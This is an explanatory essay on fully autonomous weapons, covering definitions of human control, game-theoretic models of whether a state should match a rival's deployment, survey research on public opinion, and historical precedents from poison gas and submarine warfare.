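# Arms races and human control over fully autonomous weapons

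## What autonomous weapons, human control and strategic stability mean

A fully autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many armed forces expect a person to approve an attack first, and a rival that drops this step puts pressure on them to change their rules. Suppose state A requires an officer to approve the target of every drone strike, while its rival B fields attack drones that need no approval. B's drones keep working when A jams their radio links, and they lose no time waiting for a person to decide. A can keep its rule and spend money on defences or on radio links that are harder to jam. It can relax the rule for shooting down incoming drones but keep it for attacks on B's territory. It can also drop the rule altogether, or try to negotiate a limit that binds both states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense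 Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, US officials have stated that the United States may be compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

### Definition by the human's role

States have not agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon. A widely used definition comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets US policy. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means singling out an object, or a particular group of objects, for attack. Engaging it means using force against it.

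Whether a weapon meets the US definition depends on what a human must still do, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the Harpy arguably met the definition in the early 1990s, because it could already find and attack radar transmitters by itself. A present-day drone that plans its own route and recognises vehicles with a neural network is only semi-autonomous in US terms if a person must pick each target.

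The US category of autonomous weapons includes those that a human supervises and can stop. The Congressional Research Service uses the same definition for "full autonomy" but puts supervised weapons in a separate category, so people who cite one text can count different weapons from people who cite the other. The narrower term, "fully autonomous", applies to a weapon only when no human approves or supervises the individual attack.

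The other complication is that an operator may select a group of targets. A weapon that attacks a specific group that the operator selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, still counts as semi-autonomous, but a general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify as a specific group. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether the brigade's original choice still covers those tanks.

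### The steps of one attack

Soldiers call the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it the kill chain. The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, lists the steps of a common military version as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Dividing the sequence slightly differently, into find, identify, select, approve, strike and assess, makes the human's role easier to see.

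An attack by a small drone on an armoured vehicle some kilometres behind the front might begin when a reconnaissance drone detects something warm moving along a track. A soldier at a screen, or recognition software, identifies it as an enemy troop carrier rather than a tractor or an ambulance. Someone selects it as the target over the truck behind it. A commander considers who else is nearby and whether the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when troops may fire) permit the attack, then approves it. The pilot flies the attack drone into the vehicle, and the reconnaissance drone stays overhead so that its crew can assess the damage. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the usual crew for such a Ukrainian or Russian mission at three to six people: a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares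 the explosive, and the commander who decides whether to attack.

The phrases "in", "on" and "out of" the loop describe how much of this a human still does between launch and strike.

| Arrangement | What the human does | If the human does nothing | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects or approves each target | No attack | No attack, unless the human has already approved the target and the drone can finish alone |
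| On the loop | Watches and can stop the attack | The attack goes ahead | The drone breaks off or carries on unsupervised, depending on its programming |
| Out of the loop | Switches the weapon on and sets its limits | The attack goes ahead | No change |

Even with a human in the loop, software can do a great deal. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target through the final dive after losing the link to the operator, but they were still semi-autonomous because a person had chosen the target. With a human out of the loop, the commander delegates, giving the machine authority in advance to attack within set limits of target, place and time. In the example, the commander would approve a search of the track for troop carriers between noon and one o'clock, before anyone knew which vehicle would be there or who would be standing beside it.

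Much of the military interest in taking this step comes from the vulnerability of the radio link. Jamming, hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all cut it, and according to CSIS, most current drones then fall out of the sky or drift off course. A person on the loop also needs a working link, and enough time to react, to supervise the weapon. If either is missing, that person is out of the loop in practice, even if the weapon is officially classified as supervised.

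CSIS also argues that people wrongly look for autonomy in the weapon itself rather than in the software that directs it. Battlefield software already combines sensor feeds and assigns tasks to many drones at once, and CSIS expects it soon to choose targets and order strikes without an operator. The drone that carries out such an order may be simple. CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any software that can select and engage targets, wherever it runs. This fits a test based on the human's role, since it makes no difference to the people in the troop carrier which computer chose them. A targeting program would not count as an autonomous weapon if a commander decides on each target it proposes, because a human is then in the loop.

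### Capability, authorisation and declaration

Public debate about these weapons often fails to distinguish what a weapon can do, what its user has authorised it to do, and what a state declares about it. The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the US arms company Anduril, show how much descriptions of one weapon can differ. Just Security reports that the Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final decision to attack or abort, which puts the human in the loop. The evidence on actual use comes from the manufacturer, so it deserves some caution. Even so, the same aircraft can fit three categories, depending on whether it is classified by what it can do, how it is marketed or how it is said to be used.

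Moving a weapon from one category to another may take no new hardware. Engineers could remove the approval prompt in a software update, or a commander could order crews to let the drones proceed whenever the link drops. Some weapons already have a switch for this. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that the Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships against missiles and aircraft, normally fires under direct human control, but its operator can turn on an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. The operator is still there to supervise the gun, whereas a similar switch on an attack drone far from its crew could leave nobody supervising.

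Declarations can be stricter than the rules behind them. In 2026 a US defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that department policy meant "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited the directive in support (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive contains no such requirement. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote it in 2023, writes that his office deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". Such a declaration may still describe what the forces do now, but it does not bind them to keep doing it.

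B's intelligence officers can photograph A's drones and read A's speeches, but the software settings and the crews' orders are much harder to see, and A can change both overnight. Even capability is hard to judge. Just Security relays reports that Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets with no operator. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but elsewhere in the same paper it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. A cautious planner will probably assume that the most worrying of these accounts is true.

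### Two standards of human control

Governments and campaigners disagree about how much a human must contribute. The US standard requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", but it doesn't specify a fixed level. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

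The rival standard is "meaningful human control", a phrase that the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* traces to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, broke it down into three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions, they have enough information about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the attack is lawful, and they are trained to use a weapon that has been tested.

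The US standard and meaningful human control can lead to different judgements of one of Horowitz's examples, in which a pilot launches a missile into an area without communications. The missile switches on its seeker, uses image-recognition software to look for an enemy aircraft and destroys the one it finds, and nobody can call it back. For Horowitz this satisfies the US standard, because a commander authorised the use of force and a pilot decided to launch. Under meaningful human control, the answer would depend on how much the pilot knew about what else was flying in the area. Horowitz writes that the US government rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. He and Paul Scharre had argued in Just Security that a definition cannot capture what is new about autonomy if it rules out weapons that have been in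 uncontroversial use for decades.

That objection works against a demand for constant supervision, but less well against the version that Horowitz and Scharre themselves set out, which they based on how forces use weapons today. Meaningful human control has a different weakness, which is that there is no consensus on the threshold a weapon would have to meet, though forty-two states endorsed the idea in a joint statement at UN talks in September 2025, according to The Cove. The positions can also overlap. Britain's defence ministry uses the term "meaningful human control" but explains it as "context-appropriate human involvement", which is close to the American wording.

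The standard state A chooses affects how visibly its practice can shift. If A requires an officer to approve every target, it must rewrite or break that rule to match B. If A requires "appropriate" judgment, it can have the human approve the launch instead of each target, call that appropriate in the new circumstances, and leave the text unchanged. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the US directive, allows similar flexibility. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, so a human on the loop could meet the definition without approving any targets.

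### Doctrine, stability and escalation

Doctrine is the set of principles and procedures by which a force expects to fight. A state's human control doctrine is the part that sets out which decisions to use force a machine may make, and under what conditions. For example, A requires an officer to approve each drone strike. Such rules commonly distinguish between defensive and offensive roles. In a defensive role, the weapon protects a defined place, ship or unit against incoming missiles, drones or aircraft. In an offensive role, it seeks targets in territory or waters that the attacker does not hold.

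A change of doctrine that one state considers defensive can look threatening to another. Suppose A lets its coastal drones attack without approval so that B cannot disable them by jamming. B sees drones that could now cross the strait and strike without any link to their crews, so it loosens its own rules. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. It can arise even if neither side intends aggression, and reassurance is difficult because neither can inspect the other's software.

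Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for arms in peacetime. The first part is called crisis stability, and the second is called arms race stability. Crisis stability between two rivals, A and B, is weaker if B's drones could destroy most of A's on the ground within an hour, because A then has a reason to launch before B does. Arms race stability is weaker if A can offset each new squadron of B's drones only by building another of its own. A step that strengthens one kind of stability can weaken the other. If A buys enough drones to be sure that some would survive a surprise attack, it has less reason to strike first, but B may respond by building more.

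Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict. For example, if state B's drone sinks state A's patrol boat and A responds by bombing the drone's base in B, a clash at sea has escalated into an attack on B's homeland. States sometimes escalate on purpose to force the other side to back down, but they can also escalate by accident. Some writers use the term "flash war" for an extreme form of accidental escalation, in which automated systems react to each other in a rapid, unintended exchange of attacks.

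Keeping a human in the loop may not remove this danger. One reason is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Cove discusses the disputed case of Lavender, an Israeli system used in the war in Gaza. According to press reports based on six unnamed intelligence officers, personnel approved its recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military rejects that account and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. If the reports are right, a human reviewed each target but had little time to check it.

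## Whether to follow a rival that deploys first: a worked model

When a rival fields fully autonomous weapons, a state that requires human approval for every attack must decide whether to keep that rule. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple way to model this decision. Suppose the state and its rival are similar in strength, and each chooses between keeping human approval for every attack (H) and going fully autonomous (A). Each outcome has a payoff, a number for how good it is for the state, counting military advantage, cost and the danger of accidents. The rival faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

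| Outcome (payoff to the state) | Version 1: prisoner's dilemma | Version 2: stag hunt | Version 3: counter-measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep H | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the state goes to A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival goes to A | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both go to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Three versions of the game

Version 1 is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the rival keeps H, the state gets 3 by keeping H and 4 by switching to A, because its drones can then strike while the rival's crews are still waiting for approval. If the rival has switched to A, the state gets 0 with H and 1 with A. Switching gains the state one point either way, so it does not need to guess what its rival will do. The rival has the same incentive, and if both switch, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get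 if both kept H. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, presents a defence minister's choice about autonomous strike drones in this form.

Version 2 changes one number. Suppose the weapons are unreliable and sometimes attack the wrong vehicles or their own side's troops. A state that fields them alone then gets 2 instead of 4, less than it would get from mutual restraint. The result is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together but will lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) uses the story to explain how states that all want the same outcome can still fail to reach it. Each hunter will stay at his post only if he expects the others to stay at theirs.

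How confident must the state be? Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps H. Keeping H brings 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 3*p*. Switching to A brings 2 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, which comes to 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Keeping H is at least as good when

3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, so 2*p* ≥ 1, so *p* ≥ ½.

At a probability of exactly one half, both choices are worth 1.5. The threshold rises with the payoff from fielding the weapons alone. If that payoff is 2.5, the state needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back, and if it is 2.9, the state needs to be about 91% sure.

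Version 3 keeps the unreliable weapons and adds counter-measures such as jamming and decoys. These weaken the rival's attack, so a state that is alone in keeping H gets 1.5 instead of 0. The state now gets 3 from H and 2 from A if the rival keeps H, and 1.5 from H and 1 from A if the rival chooses A. It can therefore keep its rule whatever it believes about the rival. This result depends on both the unreliable weapons and the counter-measures. If counter-measures work but a state alone in choosing A still gets 4, each side does best by choosing the opposite of the other, as in the game of Chicken.

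### What "we must match them" assumes

The claim that a state must match its rival is true in the prisoner's dilemma and false in the version with counter-measures. In the stag hunt, it depends on what the rival is likely to do. People who disagree about the claim may therefore agree on the logic but differ over how much a state gains by fielding such weapons alone and how badly it fares if it alone refuses. Writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) are having a similar argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts that Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, consider the race to build it a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, because racing raises the danger of great-power war and of losing control.

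Once the rival has openly deployed, *p* is zero and the gain from going first no longer counts. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the state then gets 0 if it holds out and 1 if it matches, so it does better to match. Unreliability is therefore a good reason not to go first but a weaker reason not to follow, unless it also makes the rival's weapons less dangerous. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if competitors turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad" (quoted in Scharre 2021, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*). A state that holds out gets close to 0 if fast, bad decisions still win battles, but it may do nearly as well as in Version 3 if they mostly waste drones.

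Arguments for matching a rival can also leave out a possible outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building because he thought Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built one and, apart from the expense, no worse off than before if both did. Jervis points out that he never considered that neither side might build, which corresponds to the outcome worth 3 to each side in the model.

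### Jervis on the security dilemma

Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited, of being the only one to hold back, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive being exploited doesn't have to act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat and can wait to see what its rival does. His example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to cope with a Soviet lead, while advocates expected one to be catastrophic.

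Jervis also asks whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether a state can tell a rival's offensive forces from its defensive ones. The worst case is when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of force look alike. States that want only to keep what they have then buy the same arms as aggressors, and striking first seems the best protection. Where defence has the advantage and the forces look different, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone.

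The case for treating defensive delegation as less provocative is strongest for fixed weapons and weakens as weapons become more mobile. A gun fixed beside an air base cannot cross a border, and Jervis treats immobility as the clearest mark of a defensive weapon. A long-range drone that guards a coast looks the same as one meant for bombing the neighbour's airfields. Even short-range defences can help an attacker. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield.

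### Why restraint is hard to believe

Rivals usually face each other repeatedly, which should make restraint easier. Jervis explains that defecting is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but not in one repeated indefinitely, because each player can then make its restraint depend on the other's. This works only if each side can see what the other did last time. Satellites and inspectors can provide much of that information for battleships and missile silos.

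Software settings are harder to check. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, doubt that any state would open its weapons software to inspectors. They add that a state that did could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving. They suggest instead checking recorded data after a suspect attack.

A clean inspection may prove little if cheating is easy to hide. Suppose the state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival keeps H, below the 50% needed for restraint in the stag hunt. If cheating required hardware that inspectors would find nine times out of ten, a clean inspection would raise the estimate to 87%. If inspectors would catch cheating only one time in ten, the same result would raise it to just 43%, which is still too low. These figures are illustrative too, but two states that both prefer restraint could inspect each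 other, find nothing and still abandon restraint.

Even with an accurate report on the rival's current settings, the state could not be sure that the rival would ask for human approval on the first night of a war, when the temptation to switch to full autonomy is greatest. Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to a policy. The rival has the same doubts about the state, and if either side voices its doubts, the other has more reason to expect that side to switch.

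### Whether this is an arms race

Altmann and Sauer argue that if one of the technologically leading states deployed autonomous weapons, others would very probably follow. The weapons' speed gives them a reason to, and the technology is easier to obtain than that for nuclear weapons, which need ores and centrifuges. Many parts come from civilian industry. They note that the price of lidar, the laser sensors used in self-driving cars, had recently fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. The rest is largely software, which rivals can copy or steal. Any country already developing armed drones could therefore add some autonomy, and by their count the number of these countries rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Each country would watch the others, speculate about what it could not see and hurry to avoid falling behind, perhaps too fast for diplomats to agree on limits.

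Most of this shows that rivals could follow, which is easier to establish than that they would gain by following. To argue that they would gain, Altmann and Sauer rely mainly on the tactical value of speed, so their argument is strongest if the payoffs resemble the prisoner's dilemma. But they also say that autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces a reason to keep a person in the chain.

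Scharre accepts that competition could push humans out of decisions but denies that it amounts to an arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals, driven by their competition. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition", in which the difficulty is getting armed forces to use the technology well. *AI and Arms Races*, published by the Washington policy institute CEPA, adds that an AI race can be measured in so many ways that a careful selection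 of measures can support almost any story.

The spending test suits battleships better than software. If autonomy is as cheap as Altmann and Sauer think, two states could remove human approval from most of their drones without a noticeable change in either budget. Altmann and Sauer use a looser idea from the US Office of Technology Assessment, that a deployment is destabilising if it is likely to provoke a response that leads in turn to a still larger deployment. Scharre calls the situation a security dilemma, though he grants that "arms race" fits in the biologist's sense, in which predator and prey both become faster and neither gains. He advises states not to talk of an arms race, because leaders who believe they are in one may test their weapons less thoroughly.

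### Possible responses

**Match fully.** In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, matching a rival that has already deployed raises the state's payoff from 0 to 1. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment between humans and AI. But haste can change the payoffs by making weapons less safe. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft whose developers, pressed for time, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed nineteen service members. If both sides rush out weapons so unsafe that mutual deployment is worth less than 0, the state is better off holding out alone, even without counter-measures. Mutual deployment also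 brings the risk of a flash war.

**The state could delegate only under set conditions.** If it relaxes the rule only for defence against incoming missiles and drones, it gains speed where it needs it most and threatens the rival less than it would with autonomous attack drones. Work took a similar position in 2016, in remarks quoted by Altmann and Sauer. He said the United States would delegate only where events move faster than people can react, such as in cyber and electronic warfare, but conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. The rival also has to believe the conditions will hold.

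**Building counter-measures** reduces the disadvantage of holding out and lets the state keep its own rule. Altmann and Sauer list lasers, microwaves, jammers, nets and trained hunting birds. Not all of these suit the purpose, since jamming a control link cannot stop a drone that operates without one, though jamming satellite navigation might. Swarms are harder to stop because they can attack from many directions at once, and Altmann and Sauer consider it unclear whether the drones or the defences will prevail. Jervis would ask how much the state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Early answers can be wrong. The first analyses of the 1973 war suggested that cheap missiles had given defenders the advantage over tanks and aircraft, but later studies cast doubt on this.

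The state could **threaten a different reply** to an autonomous attack, such as sanctions or air strikes by piloted aircraft on the launch sites. If the rival believes the threat, it has less to gain from deploying alone. A threat tied to the damage done is easier to carry out than one tied to autonomy, because the state may be unable to prove that no human approved the attack. Jervis warns that coercion is likely to fail unless the other side regards a breakdown as the worst outcome, and that it may convince the rival that the state is aggressive.

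**Negotiate.** Both sides get 3 only if both hold back. Altmann and Sauer favour a treaty ban, and Sauer (2021) argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits. In an essay for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Altmann wrote that no state could yet claim to need these weapons because its rivals had them, since no state had them. That argument no longer applies once a rival deploys. Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because the military incentives are too strong, and proposes narrower measures. The model helps show where they disagree. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement, so the agreement needs penalties or reliable checks. In the stag hunt, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it expects the other to do so.

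A state can combine several of these. For example, counter-measures make negotiation safer because, as Jervis argues, a state can more easily trust its rival if it could withstand being cheated.

### Whether a rival's weapons change public opinion

Elected governments also have to consider what voters will accept. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* presents a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. It found that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, with nearly 40% of all respondents strongly opposed. Carpenter asked about the weapons without describing any particular situation.

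Michael Horowitz then ran survey experiments, which gave groups of respondents different background information before they answered. His 2016 essay, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, concludes that opposition is "contextual" and that support rises when the weapons seem more necessary. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a report of a talk published in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, quotes him saying that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. His essay gives no percentage for that effect, and he used a convenience sample, which does not represent the whole population.

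In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter replied that Horowitz had tested only favourable scenarios, such as weapons that protect American troops, and none in which they malfunction or kill civilians. Without such framing, 48% of his respondents opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. She added that 50% remained strongly opposed after hearing the favourable descriptions. That figure is hard to reconcile with a baseline of 48% opposed in total, so it does not reliably show how far opinion moved. Her objection to the choice of scenarios is still valid. Horowitz answered that he wanted to test how firm the opposition was, and that arguments of this kind would shape any real debate.

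Later research suggests that public support for autonomous weapons depends a good deal on how well they perform. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, propose that public attitudes may reflect doubts about effectiveness as much as moral objections. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways across the four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, but the experiment did not vary which weapons the enemy had.

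In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Of six military uses of AI, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People with more hawkish views and Europeans who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI in general. These are correlations, so they cannot show how opinion would respond if Russia or another rival deployed fully autonomous weapons.

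The most direct test is *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for the weapons, although the abstract gives no effect size. The researchers attribute the increase to concern about security, but news about allies is an odd reason to worry about security, and some respondents may simply have concluded that the weapons were becoming normal. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so a government that matched its rival would not necessarily lose public support for negotiating with it.

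## Poison gas and submarine warfare: earlier restraints tested by a rival

States faced a similar choice in the first half of the twentieth century over whether to keep their peacetime limits on poison gas and submarines when at war. In the First World War, Britain responded to German gas attacks with its own just over five months later. In the Second World War, the main powers made no significant use of gas against each other on the battlefield, but they all abandoned the rules on submarines.

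### From Ypres to Loos, 1915

The pre-war limit on gas was narrow. The 1899 Hague *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* prohibited its parties from using projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, and it bound them only in wars between parties.

Armies tried gas several times before it worked. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) recounts that French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, and that Germany fired 3,000 shells of irritant at British troops that October and 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians in January 1915. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas killed or injured 6,000 French troops and caused panic. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied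 that the 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles. The canisters were not projectiles, but Germany had already fired gas shells twice.

Germany acted partly out of fear of coming second. It knew about the French grenades, and American newspapers had wrongly reported that France had an artillery shell filled with poison gas. Scharre and Lamberth think this report may have been enough to spur Germany on, in which case Germany broke the limit partly because of a weapon that France did not have.

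Sir John French, who commanded the British army in France, asked London for gas the day after the attack. In May Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, announced that Britain would retaliate with gas. The army needed chlorine, cylinders and trained crews, and first released gas on 25 September at Loos in northern France, 156 days after Ypres. Some of the gas blew back over the British lines. Soon both sides were firing gas from artillery and mortars, and by the end of the war the combatants had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and few of them were soldiers with protective gear. By matching Germany, Britain avoided being the only side without gas, but neither side gained a lasting advantage.

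### Why gas stayed in the depots in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war. Many states declared on joining that the ban would lapse if an enemy used gas against them, which made it a promise not to use gas first. When war came, the British, Americans, Germans and Russians each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas.

The best evidence that fear of retaliation restrained the powers in the Second World War is that they showed less restraint towards people who could not retaliate. Japan used small amounts of gas against China, which had none. Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust but did not use gas in battle against powers that could reply in kind, apart from a few incidents in Poland that may have been unauthorised. The law alone cannot explain this pattern, because a treaty had failed to prevent gas attacks in 1915.

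Militaries also expected less from gas than they had in 1915, when armies were desperate to break the stalemate and did not yet know what it could do. British planners in the Second World War expected explosive bombs to work better than gas against German troops landing on the beaches, and meant to use gas against enemy-held ports, where the dockworkers would have no masks. But the threat of gas alone forces soldiers into masks that restrict their sight, breathing and aim, and Scharre and Lamberth argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that counted. In terms of the earlier model, a side that alone held back was in less danger because it had masks, and using gas first offered less gain because the enemy might reply in kind.

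Some historians add that armies were not ready to fight with gas. The armies had stockpiles, but a gas campaign also needs commanders who want it and troops who can exploit it. At Ypres, the Germans had failed to push through the gap partly because their own men hesitated to walk into the cloud. Unreadiness could delay first use, but it would hardly have stopped a government that expected gas to win the war.

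Scharre and Lamberth also draw on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how enemies reach limits without talking. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiation, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Leaders could also keep gas in central stores, away from junior officers, but had no such control over bombing. In August 1940 German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides went on to attack cities deliberately.

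### Submarines and the safety of crews

The rules for submarines came from a law written for surface ships. A warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to warn a merchant ship, search it for contraband and bring the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its concealment, its main protection, and had no room for another ship's crew.

German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at the start of the First World War. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect blockading Germany. Three months later Germany declared a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States, still neutral, proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany accepted but Britain refused.

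In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. The United States protested that submarines could not attack commerce without disregarding "fairness, reason, justice, and humanity". After another sinking and a further protest, Germany ordered its commanders in August not to sink passenger ships without warning. American pressure led to partial restraint, though attacks stopped and resumed through 1916. In January 1917 Germany gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare to break the stalemate, and in April the United States declared war.

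Britain had made it harder for Germany to comply. The government began arming merchant ships in 1913 and told Parliament that the guns were purely defensive, but it instructed captains to fire on any submarine plainly pursuing them, even if it had not attacked. A German commander who surfaced to give a warning could expect to be shot at or rammed. The US government objected in 1916 that such guns looked offensive, since they served to prevent warning and search. This is an example of the security dilemma that Jervis describes, because the same guns could be seen as defensive or offensive.

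Diplomats restated the old rule in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a 1936 protocol but did not solve the practical problem. Holland notes in a review of the book *Execute Against Japan* that Hyman Rickover, then a US Navy lieutenant, predicted in 1935 that navies would have to abandon the rule whatever the treaties required. When Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines that same day to follow the rule. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and even unarmed ones could now report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on several classes of ship.

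### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States, which had gone to war in 1917 over unrestricted submarine warfare, adopted it within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. According to HistoryNet's review *Execute Against Japan*, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare at 5:52 p.m. Eastern time, about four and a half hours after the attack began. Holland adds that Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, had given a similar order after only two hours.

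They could act so fast because the navy had prepared the change. In *Execute Against Japan*, Holwitt (2009), a US submarine officer and historian, concludes that the decision was "not made on a whim or in reprisal". As early as 1919, a panel of submarine officers had written that the quickest way to defeat Japan was to cut its sea communications. A Naval War College memorandum recommended unrestricted warfare in March 1941. According to a review of the book by Wisecup (2010), a rear admiral, the General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, rejected the recommendation, but Stark kept it. Stark knew that the State Department would never agree, so he did not ask. He wrote to Hart, and an officer carried the message to the Philippines and explained it in person.

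Naval officers therefore made the decision almost entirely without their civilian superiors. Stark met President Roosevelt briefly that day and may have mentioned the order, but Holland finds no evidence that they discussed the policy. Roosevelt had publicly condemned unrestricted submarine warfare, so his speeches would have misled anyone in Tokyo who used them to judge American intentions.

Japan had broken the rule first. One of its submarines sank an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Holwitt thinks officials in Washington probably did not know this when they issued the order, and would have issued it anyway. The case is therefore weak evidence that states drop a limit because a rival has. It better supports the idea that armed forces prepare to drop limits they consider too burdensome and use the outbreak of war to do so.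 But Holwitt argues that Germany's example played a part, because its Atlantic campaign made an American one seem permissible.

The military gain was large. Japan depended on imports and started the war with about 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping. American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totalling almost 4.8 million tons. The submarine force made up about 1.6% of the US Navy's personnel but accounted for 55% of all Japanese ships sunk. Under the navy's pre-war doctrine, commanders could not even try to stop and search a merchant ship sailing alone, and most Japanese merchant ships sailed alone until 1944. Holwitt doubts that the United States could have fought an effective campaign against Japanese trade under that doctrine.

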